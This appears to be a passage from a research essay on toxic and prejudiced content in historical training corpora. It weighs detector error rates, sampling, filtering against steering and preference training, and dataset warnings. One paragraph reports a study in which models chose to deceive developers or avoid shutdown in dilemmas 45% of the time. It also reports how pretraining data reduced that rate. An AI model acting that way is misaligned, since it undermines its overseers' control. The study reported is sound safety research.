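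The table below compares this detector with two others. The second row uses Celadon's results for race and origin, counting a score of 2 or more as a flag and treating Llama's labels as correct. The third row describes a hypothetical detector that is much better.

| Detector | Toxic share | Recall | Harmless passages flagged | Toxic passages missed | False alarms | Years to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
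| Illustrative | 1% | 70% | 2% | 0.9 million | 6.1 million | 77 |
| Celadon, judged by Llama | 5% | 74% | 1.4% | 4.0 million | 4.1 million | 144 |
| Much better | 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.15 million | 0.3 million | 30 |

Celadon's misses and false alarms happen to be about equal in number, so its estimate of 5% could be close to the truth even though it is wrong about millions of individual passages. This is one reason a classifier can be useful for measuring a corpus but a poor tool for deciding what to delete. The calculation assumes, however, that Llama labelled the passages correctly and that Celadon performs as well on this German text as on its test samples.

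Today's large models are much stronger than the version of Llama used to train Celadon, and it is realistic to aim for a detector of open abuse as good as the one in the third row. A developer could also have a strong model recheck only the flagged passages, about 4 billion tokens in the first example. Better models are a good answer to the objection that moderation takes too much work, but they won't make it comprehensive, because even the third detector would leave about 150,000 toxic passages in the corpus.

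### What people could learn from a sample

People can estimate how much toxic text the corpus contains by reading a random sample of passages. If they read 10,000 and found that 1% were toxic, the true share would very likely be between 0.8% and 1.2%. The reading would take one person about four weeks. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of passages read, so a corpus a hundred times larger would need no more reading for the same precision.

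A sample can also show how much a detector misses. Someone who read 10,000 of the passages that the illustrative detector had not flagged would expect to find about 31 toxic ones. Allowing for chance, this would put the number missed in the whole corpus between about 0.6 and 1.3 million, and the detector's recall between 63% and 78%. It would not show where the other missed passages were.

Gienapp and colleagues were therefore right to use a sample, but they left out the human reading that would have made it informative. They could begin with the roughly 3,900 paragraphs that Celadon gave a 3 for race and origin. At a minute each, one person could read them all in 65 hours and learn whether they contain racist propaganda, quotations from it, or horse-breeding advertisements, since the German word "Rasse" means both "race" and "breed".

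Answering more detailed questions takes more reading. The newspapers cover about 33 decades. If a researcher read 300 passages from each, a typical decade would yield only three toxic passages, too few to compare one decade with another. Reading 3,000 from each would allow a much better comparison but take about eleven months, which is still a modest amount of work for a corpus that people mean to use for years.

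Language is a bigger obstacle for multilingual collections, which are often the source of old text. Reading ten thousand passages in each of Celadon's nine languages would take about ten months, but no single person could do it. Each language needs readers who know its history well enough to recognise an outdated insult or a political allusion. Arnett and colleagues found that offensive-word lists, data and benchmarks were lacking even for the widely spoken languages they worked with.

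Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that standard German dominates their corpus, with much less text in Swiss, Austrian and Low German varieties. A detector could do well on the corpus as a whole and still misclassify most of the Low German passages, and a random sample would contain too few of them for anyone to notice the errors.

### Disagreements that more reading won't settle

People who accept Celadon's scores as correct could still disagree about which passages are toxic. Earlier sections described three rules for using such scores, and they give very different results on the German sample. The results below are ranges because Gienapp and colleagues published figures for each category but not for combinations of categories.

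| Rule for counting a text as harmful | Share of the sample | Passages in the corpus at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arnett and colleagues: a 3 in any category, or a total of 4 or more | At least 1% | At least 3 million |
| Weights & Biases: a 2 in any category, or a total of 5 or more | About 5–11% | 15–34 million |
| Apertus: any score above 0 | About 14–26% | 43–80 million |

The strictest rule could mark more than a quarter of the corpus as harmful, mainly because it would count any hint of violence. Each rule suits its makers' purpose, since Pleias wanted to preserve old documents and Weights & Biases wanted to stop a chatbot from insulting customers. A better classifier would not show which of the two is right, because they don't disagree about any fact.

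People also disagree about individual passages. Judges were not unanimous on 40% of the Dutch newspaper excerpts described earlier. At the same rate, someone would have to rule on 3.3 million of the 8.3 million passages flagged in the first example. More judges would measure the split more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether six votes out of ten were enough to remove a passage.

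The datasheet refers to language that people could find offensive "by contemporary standards", and those standards keep changing. "Neger" was an ordinary German word for a Black person well into the 20th century and is now a slur. In thirty years, readers may object to words that a moderator today would keep, so no amount of spending could produce a corpus that satisfies every later reader.

The datasheet calls moderation infeasible because of the corpus's scale and temporal range, which are different kinds of problem. A university group can't read everything, but it could score every passage and check a sample by hand. Temporal range is partly a practical problem, because historians and better models can identify what a word meant in 1750. But neither can determine how offensive a text has to be before a corpus should exclude it. The makers have to choose a rule and publish it, knowing that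 others would have chosen differently.

### Should anyone release a corpus they cannot clean?

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, raised the possibility that a dataset should not be released if nobody can clean it. They had examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 414 million web images with captions, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist stereotypes, often after searching for harmless words. A grassroots group had released the collection so that people outside the large technology companies could study and train image models.

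The collection's own filters had not worked well. Its makers used a model called CLIP to score how closely each caption matched its image, and kept only images that scored at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The filter would have rejected a caption that called her an astronaut, which scored 0.28, but accepted one that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit", which scored 0.31.

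The warning labels were unreliable too. Of the images with "Latina" in the caption, 10,658 also had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address, but the labels marked only 918 of them as unsuitable. Some of the rest were probably harmless, since "hot" has many uses.

Birhane and colleagues also point out that collecting data is much cheaper than cleaning it. LAION's makers estimated that they could add a billion images for every $5,000. The team behind ImageNet, an older collection of fewer than 15 million images, took about ten years to recommend removing some 2,700 categories, and many researchers kept using the unfiltered version. Cleaning also harms the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues report that they and the co-workers who helped them experienced discomfort, nausea and headaches while examining LAION's dataset.

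They ask whether an organisation should collect, release or use a dataset that it can't clean, but note that a rule against doing so could leave large datasets to the organisations rich enough to clean them. The calculations for the German Commons support this concern. Checking the first detector's flags would cost about $2.8 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but most university groups could not.

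A rule that applied only to release would also favour closed data, because a company that kept its training text secret would not have to clean it at all. Birhane and colleagues think such companies' automatic filters almost certainly have the same problems as LAION's, but outsiders can't check. CORAL NLP Research, the group behind the German Commons, still offers the corpus for download, so outsiders can examine it. Anyone with access to a suitable chip for a couple of weeks could score the whole corpus and publish a better toxicity table.

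Birhane and colleagues favoured a stricter licence that would limit LAION-400M to research, along with independent audits of large companies' private datasets. They did not call for LAION-400M to be withdrawn. They note that other image collections stayed in circulation after their makers retracted them, and that researchers used them in hundreds of papers.

The case for withholding a dataset is much stronger for images of abuse than for old newspapers. A photograph of a rape harms a living person each time someone copies it, so even one such image in a billion is too many. A racist editorial from 1890 is usually already on a library's website, and withholding the German Commons would not remove it. But releasing the corpus makes it easier to train a model on thousands of such editorials at once, and its makers are responsible for that risk.

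A research-only licence would not work well here. About three-quarters of the German text is in the public domain, so anyone can copy it for any purpose, and the licences on the rest permit commercial use. Gienapp and colleagues excluded text with tighter restrictions because they wanted both companies and researchers to be able to use the corpus.

A more practical rule would require the makers of a corpus to measure what they release, even if they can't clean it. They would publish a score and a date for every document, have people read a random sample, and report the results by source and period. For the German Commons, this would take a few hundred chip-hours, some work to recover the dates, and about a year of reading. The rule would still be harder on a university than on a company, but the cost would be thousands of dollars instead of millions.

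## Filtering the text or correcting the model: the experiments

A developer could score every passage of the German Commons and delete the worst ones, but the scores would not show how a model trained on the rest would behave. Researchers test this by training similar models with and without toxic text and comparing their output. Most of these experiments used web pages or forum posts, and none trained a model mainly on old text, so any conclusions about old books and newspapers are inferences.

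### Less toxic output, at a price

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on filtered versions of C4. They used the definition of toxicity behind Perspective, one of the filters that Henderson and colleagues tried on court opinions. Under that definition, text is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

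They tested the models on 100,000 unfinished passages of web text from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Each model continued each passage 25 times. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 continuations as probably toxic.

| Model | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of C4 | 87% | 44% |
| Trained on the least toxic 85% of documents | 63% | 28% |
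| Trained on the least toxic 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Trained on the least toxic 22% | 41% | 17% |
| All of C4, with an output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Least toxic 22%, with an output filter | 8% | 1% |

Filtering the training text clearly helped, but an output filter alone helped more than removing 78% of the documents. The model generated up to four continuations, and the filter used the first one that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless. If none passed, it used the least toxic one.

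The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general, about as bad as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about female actors. Its predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage from methods that correct a model after pretraining.

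Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the output of the most heavily corrected models. The raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as highly toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic. Developers who kept filtering until the score reached zero would, by the end, be removing mostly harmless text.

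For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Removing more toxic text made a model's output less toxic, but it also made the model worse at recognising toxicity when they later trained it to do so. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of the text, also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7%. Part of that loss could come from having less text to learn from. But removing the least toxic 8% instead improved question answering by 1.7% and produced the model that was best at recognising toxicity.

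They also removed whole sources from the Pile, a large mixed corpus whose books are mostly modern but include PG-19. Perspective rated the books the most toxic source, while a quality classifier rated them among the best written. Removing the books, which made up 7% of the corpus, reduced toxic output by about 6% on a combined measure but made question answering 2.7% worse. A developer deciding whether to include a library of old novels probably faces a similar trade-off, though many of the Pile's books score as toxic because of swearing and sex, which Victorian publishers mostly kept out of print.

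### Correcting the model instead of the text

Developers now commonly filter the pretraining text and correct the model later. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and personal details, then training a separate copy of the model on safety principles and merging what that copy learned into the final model. The report leaves filters for other individual harms to future work.

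The most familiar correction is to train the model on preferred answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Alternatively, people or another model chooses the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. These methods change which answers a model tends to give, but they leave much of what it learned in pretraining in place. The owner of an open model can usually undo them with a little more training.

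Steering changes the model's internal activity while it is writing. A model represents the text it has read so far as long lists of numbers. Researchers feed it toxic and harmless sentences and look for a direction in these numbers, v, that separates the two. They then push the model the other way. In simplified form,

h′ = h − αv

where h is the original list of numbers, h′ is the corrected one, and α sets how hard to push. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has numbers in a list, so different concepts end up with overlapping directions. If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, steering away from toxicity also pushes the model away from medicine, 0.8 times as far.

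Developers can also label toxic text before pretraining, so that the model learns to distinguish it from harmless text. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes adding a toxicity score to each piece of text, or a sentence labeling it toxic or non-toxic. After training, the developer begins each request with the label for harmless text. The method depends on the classifier that assigns the labels. If it misses an elegant racist essay, the model would learn to treat such essays as harmless.

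The makers of talkie, a public chatbot trained on old text, use an output filter to try to keep offensive answers from users. Such a filter's mistakes can be hard to notice. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, each n tokens long, it can't raise the model's average loss per token by more than −ln(ε)/n. Loss, a standard measure of model quality, is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. For texts of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts only 1%, the limit is 0.046, about 2% of their unfiltered model's loss. A filter that blocked every mention of actresses could therefore leave the loss almost unchanged.

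### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that filtering the training text makes steering harder. If a model rarely sees toxic text, it may not give toxicity a direction of its own. They first tested the idea on a tiny artificial model that had to fit 12 patterns into lists of four numbers. They measured a pattern's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other pattern:

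E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

When one pattern was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As the number of examples grew, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% version than in the clean one. The average gain was small, but the 25% version had more of the parts where such classifiers work best, which are the only parts steering uses.

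The table compares the clean model with the 10% version, which responded best to steering. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The ToxiGen prompts are statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

| Correction | Training text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
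| Instruction to be respectful | Clean | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 10% 4chan | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Clean | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10% 4chan | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
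| Medium steering | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. It was less toxic with each type of correction, though by only about two points after supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity but also did the most damage to the model's general ability, so it is fairer to compare results with similar losses. With weak steering, the 4chan model still has a clear advantage in that comparison. At a loss of about 2.9, however, the clean model with strong steering did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts than the 4chan model with medium steering. The 4chan model still did better on ToxiGen, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues had also used ToxiGen texts to find where the model represents toxicity.

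This is good evidence against filtering out all toxic text when the developer intends to correct the model afterwards, but it doesn't support releasing an uncorrected model trained on such text. Historical text also may not have the same effect as text from 4chan. Forum abuse is crude and easy to tell from ordinary writing, so a model could learn a distinct representation of it from a few billion tokens. A colonial administrator's report expresses contempt in the same vocabulary it uses for roads and harvests. A model may not learn a separate direction for this contempt, and Perspective might not detect whether steering had removed it.

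### Rephrasing, refusing and labelling

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared several treatments of harmful web text using models with 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or harassment, which is weak evidence of whether the model was prejudiced.

Maini and colleagues rated the text from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful. Llama 3.1, the model that rewrote passages for Common Corpus, rephrased the text rated 1 to 3 in an educational style. For text rated 4 or 5, it wrote conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request, and turned these into moral lessons. The researchers also scattered a warning marker through the harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

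| Training text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With markers, and a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't recognise a harmful request. The rephrased text helped somewhat, but the biggest improvements came from examples of how to respond and from the markers, so it is hard to tell how much of the success depended on rewriting the web pages.

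All the models had gone through safety training before this test, and immediately after that training they refused nearly everything. The differences in the table appeared only after Maini and colleagues trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. Adding the markers only during post-training still left the rate at about 30%.

One of Maini and colleagues' examples of rephrasing starts with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama turned this into a conversation in which a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that some people once did very hurtful things. The part of the conversation printed in the paper doesn't mention Duluth,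 the year, the souvenir trade or the race of the victims. Llama also made up the trees, as the mob hanged the men from a lamp post. The new version may well teach a model to treat lynching as an atrocity, but it would be useless as a historical record of the Duluth lynchings.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when the treated text first appeared. Before any post-training, the model trained entirely on safe text was again the least safe. Under ordinary use, the safest models saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. Models that saw the treated text from the start responded best to the search that avoids markers. They also answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, against 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text, which suggests that the harmful passages contained a good deal of ordinary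 knowledge.

### Removing one technical subject

Filtering worked much better in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that knew as little as possible about certain areas of biology, chosen to stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then removed any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which eliminated between 8% and 9% of the documents. In a less strict version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored many. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

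The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. On the harder of two tests of the filtered subject, they did no better than chance, while their scores on other subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing material by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models still did far worse on it than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training usually failed after a few hundred training steps.

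The filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, but they could still use the information if a user pasted it into the question, because filtering had not trained them to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberate scientific errors to make the models' answers even less accurate. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

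They were puzzled that filtering worked so well for biology when Li and Maini and their colleagues had found it unhelpful for toxicity. When they tested some of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful use than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge, which is precise and comes from a few documents, but not tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments differed in model size, filters and tests, and nobody has compared the two kinds of filtering under the same conditions.

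*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) partly tests whether filtering can weaken a tendency, though it studied text about AI. Models of the same size were given dilemmas in which the AI could deceive its developers, avoid being shut down or otherwise misbehave. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Using a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with villainous machines from fiction, reduced this to 31%. Keeping all the text and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the corpus, reduced it to 9%. This model also improved on questions that none of the added documents were based on.

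For old text, the nearest equivalent would be to give more weight to writers who opposed the prejudices of their time, such as abolitionists and suffragists. A developer could do this without deleting or rewriting anything. But a corpus contains a limited amount of their writing, and inventing more would falsify the record just as rewriting would.

### Prejudice that post-training leaves behind

A corrected model can give unobjectionable answers about race and still treat people differently because of their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) without mentioning race to the models. They collected 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a version in standard English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They then measured the probability a model assigned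 to different adjectives as descriptions of each version's writer.

The adjectives came from studies that had asked Americans about racial stereotypes since 1933. Three older models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, associated African American English most strongly with words that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three words were also among the top five that people chose for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951. Across all the models, the associations agreed most closely with the 1933 answers and less with those from each later study.

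Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers became much more favourable, while the change in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI changed more than the feedback between these two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, but the result fits the wider pattern. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice.

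The prejudice also affected decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

These models learned mainly from the web, so stereotypes that match those of 1933 can't simply be blamed on old books. Hofmann and colleagues point to modern parodies of Black speech as one possible source. They also explain that post-training did not fix the problem because the developers' examples taught models not to insult Black people, but none taught them to treat speakers of the two dialects alike.

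*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and all three favoured standard English. The gap was moderate for how articulate a tweet seemed and negligible for determination. Some of the gap in how articulate the tweets seemed may be due to the translators, who could have tidied up the tweets while putting them into standard English. When the models rated both versions together, as a recruiter might compare two applications, DeepSeek-V3's bias grew by about half on average.

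Telling the models which dialect they were reading did not reduce their bias, and in the side-by-side test it made two of them more biased. Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions the same rating. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others, but the researchers contradict themselves about which traits improved.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found similar prejudice in judgements about housing, including against speakers of Nigerian varieties of English. Training on preferred answers may even reinforce this prejudice, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that reward models often favour mainstream white English over African American English. The models that Hofmann and Kondapally and their colleagues tested are much less capable than today's best models, which may show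 less prejudice.

Developers who train on old text can correct only the prejudices they think to test for. Many developers now test for racism against Black Americans, but far fewer would check whether a model distrusts a witness with an Irish surname or assumes that a Catholic official takes orders from Rome. Both prejudices were common in 19th-century newspapers.

### Why a period's attitudes are harder to remove

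Suppose a filter removes 95% of the documents it targets. If a laboratory method appears in 20 documents, about one will remain, and a model may never learn the method from it. By the earlier estimate, an equally thorough filter would leave about 150,000 toxic passages in the German Commons, far more than a model needs to learn what many Germans of the period thought of Jews or Africans.

A technical subject also has its own vocabulary. A document that uses two terms from a virology list is usually about virology, and removing it by mistake does little harm to what a model learns about history or law. A period's attitudes, by contrast, are spread across its advertisements, sermons, statutes and jokes, mostly in ordinary words. A newspaper that reports every burglary by a Black man and none by a white man may contain no sentence that a filter should remove. To remove the attitude, a developer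 would have to delete the burglary reports, and eventually much of the newspaper.

Experts can also mostly agree on whether a document explains how to modify a virus, but the people who judged the Dutch newspaper excerpts often disagreed about a single highlighted word.

Finally, a model may be able to infer an attitude from text that doesn't express it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give archaic names when asked for a bird species. The model then began to behave like someone from the 19th century on unrelated subjects. A toxicity filter would not remove a list of bird names. The effect was much weaker in one open model and absent in another, and GPT-4.1's earlier training had included a great deal of text about the 19th century. It probably linked the names to the period and drew on that earlier training. A model trained on a thoroughly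 filtered corpus would be less able to do this.

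## Publishing unaltered text with a warning: Harvard's books and other archives

Removing a period's attitudes from its writing would mean removing much of the writing, and many libraries and universities that release old text don't try. They publish the text unaltered and describe its content in a short warning, a longer datasheet or labels on individual passages. Each developer then decides what to filter and how to correct the finished model. How well this works depends on how informative the description is and whether developers see it.

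### Harvard's two notices

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe turning the scans into a dataset of 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, in more than 250 languages. The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, published the dataset partly to give AI developers better training data.

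The group did not change the wording. For books in the five most common languages, a program rejoined words split across lines and removed some page numbers, which shortened the text by about 1%. The dataset also includes the original version, so users can check these changes or ignore them.

Cargnelutti and colleagues' report on the Harvard books ends with a notice that some of the books contain racism, sexism, colonial attitudes and incorrect information. They kept the original wording "to retain contextual understanding and facilitate research efforts". They add that the collection was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic, so developers cannot assume that the opinions in a million books average out.

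A separate notice covers the catalogue records. It warns that records can contain transcribed slurs and dated subject terms, that they can leave out important perspectives, and that libraries are not always neutral in what they collect. Some of its wording comes from a statement that Harvard Library wrote about its own collections. Developers also use the records to select training text, and anyone who selects books by subject heading relies on a judgement that a cataloguer may have made in 1920.

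Both notices suit a person who reads one book at a time. They call for "critical awareness and cultural sensitivity", which a training program cannot exercise. The body of the report has one sentence for people who train models, a request that they use methods that account for offensive language. It doesn't name any methods, although the experiments with filtered web text show that the choice of method matters a lot.

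The report analyses the collection's dates, languages, subjects, duplicates and scan quality, but not its offensive content. About 60% of the scanned volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920, but 32% have no usable date. Some of these are periodicals, whose catalogue dates tend to show how long the title ran, not when a particular volume came out.

### What the 2026 releases added

In August 2026 the same group released the Boston newspapers and a new version of the Harvard books. Both come with many software-generated labels. None of these marks a passage as harmful, but several could help a user look for harmful passages.

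Cargnelutti and colleagues used software to split the newspaper pages into 83.1 million items. They searched these for terms from guides to race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship that the Library of Congress and its partners compiled for historians. The dataset records which terms appear in each item and how often. The researchers call these matches "naive" and warn against using them to judge what any text is about. A report of a church supper and a defence of lynching could both match "Negro". But every page has a publication year, so a historian could take 500 matching items from each decade and read them. That would use reading time far better than a random sample of the whole collection, because more than half of the items are advertisements.

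The dataset gives separate counts for two transcriptions of each item, one from a standard OCR program and one from a newer model that predicts missing letters. If only the newer transcription contains a slur, the model may have introduced it, and the user can check the scan, which is also in the dataset. The lists of people, places and organisations also need care, because the software that compiled them sometimes wrongly labels a derogatory term as a name.

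Each item also has a vector that represents its text, so a user could start from one hateful editorial and search for the items most like it. The vectors reflect which words appear but not how they relate to one another, so the results would probably include items that quote the editorial to criticize it as well as items that imitate it.

The new version of the books has labels on 1.39 billion paragraphs. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) prefer labelling to deleting, so that users don't have to accept "a global editorial decision on content". They did remove page numbers, running headers, duplicate page scans and 40,128 paragraphs of notices about library fines.

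Their labels for duplicate paragraphs could be the most useful for studying prejudice. The labels link about 124 million paragraphs that are copies or near-copies of others in the collection. A user who finds a racist passage could trace its reprints, and a developer could keep only one copy.

Another label gives each paragraph's bits per byte, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict:

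bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Here L is the model's total loss on the paragraph, computed with natural logarithms, and B is the paragraph's length in bytes. The lowest score in the collection is 0.03, for a column of a patent index that repeats "General Electric Company". The highest scores are mostly for garbled scans. The measure helps find bad scans but, like the perplexity filter tested on web pages, is of little use for finding hateful text.

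For people who don't want to work with the labels, Lowry-Duda and colleagues provide a ready-made plain version. It leaves out repeated paragraphs and those scoring below the 10th or above the 90th percentile for their book, a cut of about a fifth of the book. They acknowledge that legitimate but unusual writing, such as passages in rare languages, gets high scores. The plain version could therefore lose a Black witness's testimony that the printer spelled out in dialect, but keep the author's commentary on it in conventional prose. Users can avoid this by using the labelled text, but many will probably choose the plain version because it needs no work.

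### The questions in a datasheet

Electronic components come with a sheet that lists their characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Their list of questions covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses and maintenance.

The question about offensive content covers only people who read the text directly. Other questions come closer to covering people who use a model trained on it. These are about whether anything about the dataset could lead to unfair treatment of a group, how the dataset's users could prevent this, and which tasks they should not use it for.

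Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of the datasheet with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them through the datasheet. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wanted people to write the answers rather than software, because the work should make a dataset's creators think about what they are doing and perhaps change it. They did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains, and they note that a dataset's creators can't foresee every use of it.

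The makers of several historical datasets have answered these questions or written similar statements. The table also includes *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a corpus of modern web pages.

| Dataset | Offensive content | Advice on training models |
|---|---|---|
| *American Stories* | Possible, because the text reflects the attitudes of past editors and writers | Be cautious with generative models unless the text is filtered further |
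| Newswire | Present, because the "headlines" reflect the attitudes of their period | The same, in identical words |
| Open Korean Historical Corpus | Outdated discrimination, and propaganda from North Korean state media | Users must consider and reduce biases during training |
| *DataComp-LM* | Very plausible in the raw pages, and still possible after filtering | More research on filtering is welcome |

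*American Stories* gives inconsistent advice about training language models on its newspapers. It promotes them in the abstract for pretraining a large language model, but recommends against training generative models on them in the limitations section. In the datasheet, it only urges caution if nobody filters them further. The licence allows any use as long as the user gives credit.

The Newswire datasheet contains signs of copying. It warns about the biases of "columnists", although the makers had used a classifier to remove opinion columns, and it describes the attitudes in "headlines", although the dataset consists of articles. Several people worked on both datasets, and reusing answers saved them time. But Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to make creators think about the particular dataset they are documenting, and reusing answers defeats that purpose.

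A datasheet can also mislead about what is missing. The datasheet for *American Stories* states that no information is absent from individual entries, yet the dataset leaves 221 million advertisements untranscribed because their fonts and layouts were difficult. Slaveholders used newspaper advertisements to offer rewards for people who had escaped, so a model's training text from this dataset would probably include few of these notices. Their omission changes the picture of slavery more than deleting a list of slurs would, although it has nothing to do with moderation.

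### A warning about text that isn't there

The Korean statement is the most specific of the four. Song and colleagues say they included North Korean state media only for linguistic analysis and do not endorse its political content. They connect this purpose to South Korea's National Security Act, which restricts spreading support for the North.

However, the warning hardly applies to the published files. The corpus lists 210,469 North Korean documents but provides only their titles, links and other details, because the texts are under copyright. A model trained on the download would learn little of their propaganda unless someone followed the links and collected the articles.

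By contrast, the corpus includes the full text of 15,326 magazine documents from 1896 to 1943, a period mostly under Japanese colonial rule. The colonial government taught Japanese ideology in Korea, so some of these magazines may well contain its propaganda. Only the statement's general remarks about historical bias apply to them. A developer who took the warning literally would exclude the North Korean titles but train on the wartime magazines without checking them for propaganda.

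Song and colleagues do make it easy to act on a better warning, because each document has fields for its year, language, source and copyright status. A developer can remove a whole archive or decade with one line of code, which is impossible in the German Commons. Song and colleagues leave the developer to work out how to reduce the biases in what remains.

### The case for leaving the words alone

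A historian studying how newspapers justified lynching needs articles that the maker of a children's chatbot would want to exclude, so no single filtered version could serve them both. Anyone who receives only the cleaned copy also can't recover what was deleted. If a publisher keeps the text and labels it, developers can still delete passages themselves, and can filter the original again if better detectors become available.

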